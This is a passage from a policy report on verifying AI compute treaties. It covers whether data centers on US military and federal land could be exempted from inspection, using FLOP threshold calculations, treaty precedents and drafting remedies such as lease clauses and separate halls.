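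Slow links between groups of chips would require less trust. They would hinder training, in which chips constantly exchange large updates, more than they would hinder a chatbot, whose answers are only text. Governments could require operators to divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. If each chip does about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a group of 128 would need more than three months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 28 years to reach 10^26.

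But this would make the chips much less useful for government scientists, whose big simulations often need fast links between thousands of chips. Companies are also getting better at training over slow connections, which would weaken the limit over time.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the methods most ready to use, because they need no new technology. They would probably work worst in a classified hall, where few people know what the chips are doing and anyone who talks could go to prison. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from prosecution and cancel secrecy agreements that stop them from reporting violations. Congress would presumably have to change American secrecy law to allow that.

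### If the government keeps a tenth of the chips

Suppose a site has 1 GW of IT power, about the size planned at Savannah River, and the government keeps 10% of it. That share is an assumption, since the computing the Army might take as rent is unpublished. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the government's 100 MW runs 50,000 chips. Each can do 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second on paper, about right for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic, and 40% of that in practice. In 100 days the government's chips could do

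50,000 × 2.2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The result depends on how much work the chips do per watt. With the older H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, it would be about 2.7 × 10^26. With chips twice as efficient as Blackwell, it would be nearly 8 × 10^26. All of these are well above the thresholds in current laws and in the MIRI draft:

| Threshold | FLOP | Time on the government's 50,000 chips | Share of the whole site's computing over 100 days |
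|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval needed | 10^22 | 4 minutes | 0.0003% |
| MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 38 minutes | 0.003% |
| MIRI draft: ban on new training runs | 10^24 | 6 hours | 0.03% |
| EU AI Act: presumption of "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 2.6 days | 0.3% |
| California's SB 53: duties for frontier developers | 10^26 | 26 days | 2.6% |

The EU and California thresholds only trigger safety duties, and neither would restrict a government training its own military model.

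The last column shows the precision the checks would need. Inspectors who estimated the whole site's computing to within 3% could miss a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 100 days. To find a run of 10^24 FLOP the same way, their estimates would have to be about a hundred times more precise. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to leave significant margins of error, so MIRI's limits would require checks on individual halls or jobs. Using lower-precision arithmetic would not get around the limits, because the draft counts every operation at full value when that gives a higher total.

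### Hidden sites and hidden use

Researchers disagree about how large a secret data center could be. Scher and colleagues think that sites with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that a site with 10,000 would draw only about 10 MW and could blend in with ordinary data centers. Scher and Thiergart were also less confident earlier, suggesting that a search for secret sites might work above 50,000 chips.

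The government's 50,000 chips in the example are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. A separate secret site for them would need 100 MW of power and matching cooling, and foreign satellites would have a good chance of spotting it. A 1 GW campus already has power lines and cooling equipment that are publicly known. The campuses on federal land are publicly announced and easy to see from space, so undeclared use inside a known site is the bigger problem there.

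Baker and colleagues treat hidden clusters and undeclared use of known clusters as separate problems, and warn that an operator could hide a cluster inside a known data center. To prevent this, they suggest checking the building's design and visiting during construction, as nuclear inspectors do to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Most of the campuses on federal land are still unbuilt, so such visits could still be arranged.

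If the government puts its 50,000 chips in a sealed hall, inspectors will know where the chips are but not what they are running. Inspectors can count the chips before the hall is sealed, then meter the hall's power and fingerprint its network traffic. But the power readings might not distinguish a long weapons simulation from an AI training run. The government could also swap in more efficient chips after the count.

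Without probes inside the hall or slow links between groups of chips, inspectors would have to assume the worst and limit the hall to a fixed amount of computing power. If that limit were equivalent to 8,000 H100s, which would take about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the hall could have about 3,600 of these chips. That is less than 1% of the site. Under the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, the hall could have about 36 chips.

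The government's share of a data center's computing could grow. It might start with 10% and take 30% five years later, perhaps by renegotiating its rent. The time it needs to reach 10^26 FLOP would then fall from 26 days to about nine, without any new buildings or movement of chips. The MIRI draft requires each country to update its register of chips at least every 90 days, but the register lists the chips' location, type, number and connections, not their users. An agreement would need to make countries declare each user's share and give notice before it changed. Inspectors could check the declared share against power use if the government had a separate hall, but in a shared cluster they would need the job records.

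The government could also borrow chips for a short time. Using half the site for two weeks, it could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That would raise its average share of the site for the year only from 10% to 11.5%, so an annual audit might miss the change or attribute it to measurement error. The site's total power use would barely change, because the chips would have been busy anyway. Inspectors would need job records that the operator had committed to in advance, as with the "Mailbox" at Portsmouth, to detect the borrowing.

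The commercial tenant's records could also reveal the loan. A company that normally had 90% of the chips would have lost almost half of them for two weeks, and would have had to slow its service, delay its own training or move work elsewhere. Inspectors with access only to the commercial part of the site could notice the loss and ask where the chips had gone. If the operator said they were under maintenance, that would not explain why they were still drawing full power.

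## Whether an exemption would follow the land

A government that wanted to keep inspectors out of a data center on federal land could argue that the land's status exempts the data center from inspection. Opponents could reply that a private data center is still private on federal land. Nobody appears to have published either argument in full for these sites, so the versions here and the judgments about them are this report's own, except where a source is named.

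### The argument that the land shields the data center

The argument has four steps, and it needs all of them:

1. The site is government property under security control.
2. AI agreements will exempt such sites from inspection.
3. The host government will claim the exemption.
4. The other parties will have no way to overcome the claim.

Officials have described the data centers as part of government sites. The US Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places the project on leased land at the department's own site. On a military base, the service keeps ownership of the land, and a commander controls the road unless the service moves the fence. But owning the land gives the government little control over what happens in the building. At Portsmouth, SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and most of the land is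 private. The government has much more control at a national laboratory, which runs the supercomputer and controls entry to the site.

Nobody has yet negotiated the text that would determine whether such sites are exempt. One precedent is the American exclusion from nuclear inspections, and another is the 1963 test ban. Early that year, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections. Negotiators who couldn't agree on how to inspect military data centers could likewise leave them out.

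An AI agreement with that gap would probably achieve less than the 1963 treaty did. Underground tests spread far less fallout than atmospheric ones, but a model trained on a base is just as powerful as one trained in a commercial building. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from the principle that any place with enough computing power to break an agreement must be under that agreement's controls, which would rule out a blanket exemption for federal land. However, the paper considers only technical feasibility and leaves sovereignty aside, so it doesn't show that governments would accept the principle.

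The host government would have reasons to claim an exemption even if nobody had ever run a classified job on the chips. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, points out that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. The tenant might also encourage the claim to protect its trade secrets. American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

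The United States would presumably have joined the agreement to see inside Chinese data centers, and every site it closed to inspectors would give China a reason to close one of its own. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that nearly all countries told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and argues that preparation could make the secrecy problems of AI inspections similarly manageable. Most nuclear energy facilities are civilian, however, so this precedent is more encouraging for rented computers in Ohio than for a classified hall. The government would almost certainly claim an exemption for a weapons laboratory's classified machines. Whether it claimed one for a commercial tenant would probably depend on who was in office and how much they wanted the agreement to work.

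The claim would be hard to overcome. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. They write that countries have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the violator. The United States and China are great powers themselves and would not need a protector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose automatic triggers, so that unusual monitoring data would set off an inspection without one government having to accuse another.

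A trigger could bring inspectors to the site, but guards could still turn them away, so the agreement would also need penalties for refusal. Daley suggests agreeing in advance on the consequences of violations, such as tougher inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market. A government might accept even those penalties in exchange for a decisive lead in AI, so the risk of refusal is hard to dismiss when a superpower is involved.

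The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that agreements will exempt government land, since the parties will write the agreements and can choose not to include an exemption.

### The argument that a commercial site stays open

The opposing argument rests on four facts: the tenant is commercial, the government has found that it doesn't currently need the land, foreign investors and workers already enter, and past treaties have brought inspectors onto similar land.

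The Air Force's first offer supports the point about commercial tenants, because a data center there could spend 50 years selling only to ordinary customers. But such sites may become rarer, because as defense and intelligence agencies buy more from ordinary AI companies, fewer large data centers will be without a military customer. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a US memorandum that gives those agencies 120 days to update how they buy AI, so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors.

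The finding about the land is also poor evidence of how the Army will use the parcel 20 years after signing the lease, though it is good evidence that the Army was not using it at the time of signing. The Army intends to keep the land it offered in November 2026, which EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) describes as "non-excess".

Foreigners have been at Portsmouth from the start. Representatives of SoftBank and of the Japan External Trade Organization, a Japanese government body, joined officials when they broke ground there on March 20, 2026, according to the US Department of Energy (2026). *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that SB Energy also planned to put $33.3 billion of Japanese funding into 9.2 GW of generation for the site. But Japan is an ally, and the government could still turn away inspectors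 from a rival.

Past treaties are the best support for this argument. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors were stationed for 13 years at a plant in Utah that belonged to a private company, Hercules, and did secret military work. They checked the traffic leaving the plant, and thirty American inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia (Andersson Sundén and colleagues).

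But those inspectors had to stay outside the plant, where they could weigh and scan vehicles, as Scher and colleagues note. Watching the gate was enough because a missile has to leave by road, but AI inspectors would need to go inside.

The treaties that covered American military land all gave inspectors a written right to be there, except where the government volunteered access. They show that the United States can safely admit inspectors to such land, but they don't create any right to inspect a data center on it.

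### What each trigger would close

Both arguments therefore depend on whether the exemption is triggered by the place, the user, the purpose of the work, or the information an inspection would reveal. The table applies each trigger to four kinds of site. The classification is this report's own, because nobody has yet had to apply such wording to these sites.

| Site | Closed if place is the trigger | Closed if user is the trigger | Closed if purpose is the trigger | Closed if information is the trigger |
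|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus at a closed enrichment plant (Portsmouth) | Buildings on federal land | Nothing, while OpenAI is the only user | Nothing, unless security research starts there | Old enrichment secrets along the route |
| Base tenant with no military customer (the Air Force's Alaska terms) | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Sensitive views of the base |
| Base tenant that pays in computing (reportedly Fort Bliss) | Everything | The Army's hall, or perhaps everything if the chips are shared | The Army's military jobs, or everything | The Army's files and some job records |
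| Shared laboratory supercomputer (Lux) | Everything | The government's jobs, or everything | Security research only | Export-controlled and other sensitive files |

The difference between the rules is clearest for the base tenant with no military customer. A rule based on location would close the whole data center to inspectors. Under the other rules they could see all of it, though they might have to take a route that avoids a hangar. The difference is nearly as clear at Portsmouth, where a rule based on location would close the federal parcel and leave the rest of the campus open.

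The hardest case is a tenant that provides computing as rent, because inspectors' access to the entire site could depend on a few words in the agreement. Suppose the Army uses 5% of the chips. If the agreement exempts sites used "exclusively" for military purposes, the whole site stays open to inspectors because the other 95% of the chips serve other users. If it exempts sites "associated with" national security, the Army's 5% could close the whole site to them.

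Whether inspectors could examine a company's training runs on the laboratory supercomputer depends largely on who counts as the user. The runs are open to inspection if the user is the company that buys the time, but not if it is the laboratory that operates the machine.

"Place" needs a definition too. Moving a base's security fence to leave a data center outside would end its exemption if "place" means land inside the fence, but not if it means land the military owns. The definition could even cover neighboring private land, as the Defense Department's nuclear instruction does. A similar rule for the Energy Department could close all 17 buildings at Portsmouth to inspectors.

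### If the data center were Chinese

Suppose a Chinese cloud company builds a 1 GW data center on land that the People's Liberation Army owns but doesn't currently need. The lease runs for 50 years, and the army takes part of the rent in computing time. When American inspectors ask to visit, Beijing replies that the data center is exempt because it is on military land, even though the company is commercial.

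The US government would almost certainly reject this. The site could hold about 500,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. With chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days. Even if Chinese chips did only a quarter as much work per watt, the run would take less than 11 days.

No American official appears to have discussed this exact case, but the US government already doubts that Chinese companies are separate from the Chinese military. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, and American officials have long cited it to justify limits on chip exports. A 2021 law tells the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, and a company's location in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone" can count as evidence that it belongs on the list.

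Congress has since barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI systems from China, naming DeepSeek in particular, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The ban covers what American agencies use, so it is only indirect evidence about inspections. But a government that won't let its contractors use DeepSeek's models would be unlikely to trust the company's own account of what it was training on an army base.

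Chinese officials could make the same complaint about the United States. Stacie Pettyjohn, the defense analyst who criticized the Air Force's plan, told Defense One that it fits a policy of "blurring the lines between private and public", which in some ways resembles "authoritarian states like China". She was not talking about inspections, but a Chinese negotiator could use her comparison. The negotiator could also cite the memorandum that Fudan University's analysis describes, because the memorandum calls for closer ties between commercial AI companies and the American military.

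American officials could fairly answer that an American company can take the Pentagon to court and that reporters can write about what it does on a base, while a Chinese company is much less able to refuse its government. This makes an American company's assurances more believable, but China would not sign an agreement that accepted American assurances on trust while sending inspectors to check Chinese ones.

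The strength of the security objection depends partly on who the inspectors are. The two-country treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. If only the United States and China made an agreement, Chinese officials would therefore probably inspect Fort Bliss, and American officials would inspect the army land in China. An international inspectorate would make it somewhat harder for either government to call every visit espionage, but each would still worry about whom the inspectors reported to.

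Washington might claim the exemption anyway, since governments often want exceptions they would refuse to others. Reciprocity restrains only a government that wants the agreement to last. As Daley points out, if a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the country in front would have little reason to accept any monitoring. But if Washington wants to know what China is training, it would lose more than it gained from an exemption for military land, because China would get the same one.

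### Drafting remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to cover every large group of chips, whoever owns them and wherever they are, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. A data center would then be covered regardless of who its tenant or landlord was, or whether it was inside a fenced government site. Large data centers could remain privately owned and in their current locations, as long as they accepted monitoring.

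This remedy would also cover the weapons laboratories, so the checks would have to meet a higher technical standard. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that strict rules may need checks that withstand deliberate cheating, especially if military AI gets no exemption. Such checks don't exist yet for large data centers. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could then verify rules on data center computing, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible.

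Raising the size threshold would exempt the smaller government machines from inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters. A threshold of 50,000 H100s, for example, would exclude Lux and Equinox but include Solstice and every building planned at Portsmouth. But a government could build a site just below the threshold and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP there in about two months.

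Delaying inspections could also make full coverage easier to accept. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might check some uses of AI models only after an agreed period, once the information had become less sensitive. A weapons laboratory could record a fingerprint of each job now and open the records a year later, and the fingerprint would reveal any changes made in between. But a forbidden model could then exist for a year before inspectors found out. Daley warns that inspectors get "information, not a warning" if they find a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

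A narrower remedy is to exempt only a physically separate hall, with its own entrance, network and power meter, and open the rest of the site to inspectors. Inspectors could also visit during construction, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but they would still not know what was happening inside the hall. The developer would have to duplicate some equipment, and the Army could no longer run its jobs on any idle chip.

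Ideally, AI data centers would not be on military sites at all. Scher and Thiergart think governments could put a rule against this into practice within one or two years. Harack and colleagues similarly advise against putting AI equipment at sites that make or maintain weapons. They warn that doing so could make an otherwise workable inspection plan impossible, or force a government to move the equipment in a hurry. For the bases and weapons sites that the US government has already chosen, a separate hall is the next best option.

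A cap on exempt computing would limit what could happen in such halls, but it has to apply to the whole country. Suppose the agreement instead let each site exempt the equivalent of 8,000 H100s. The Air Force and the Army have advertised land at 19 bases, so the military could end up with

19 × 8,000 = 152,000 exempt chips.

If they could all work on one job, they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Harack and colleagues think it is prudent to assume that the losses will become small. Under a national cap of 8,000, the same run would take about a year. The Pentagon, the weapons laboratories and the intelligence agencies would then have to share that allowance, and all would probably want more.

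The United States could adopt the last remedy, writing consent to inspection into leases, without waiting for China or a treaty. A clause could require the developer, its tenants and their larger customers to accept inspections under any AI agreement the country later joins. It could also require the military to give inspectors a route to the data center and to keep any later classified work in a separate hall.

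Developers would not like an open-ended promise. Lenders might charge more, and bidders might offer less rent or not bid at all. The lack of bids is a real risk, since the Air Force got none for Arnold. The government could reduce the uncertainty by limiting the number and length of visits, protecting trade secrets and paying for lost computing time. Changing the terms later would probably cost more. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could bring chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property, but it would have to compensate the owners.

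A lease clause consenting to inspections would also bind only the companies. The president could still refuse to let inspectors onto the land, so the clause would work best alongside a treaty that limited the government's right to refuse. A lease for the federal part of Portsmouth would not cover the private part.

Timing matters more for leases than for the other remedies, because a signed lease may run for 25 or 50 years, whereas a treaty can come later. The Army could still add the clause to its nine-base offer, either by amending the notice before bidding closes in January 2027 or during negotiations with the winners.
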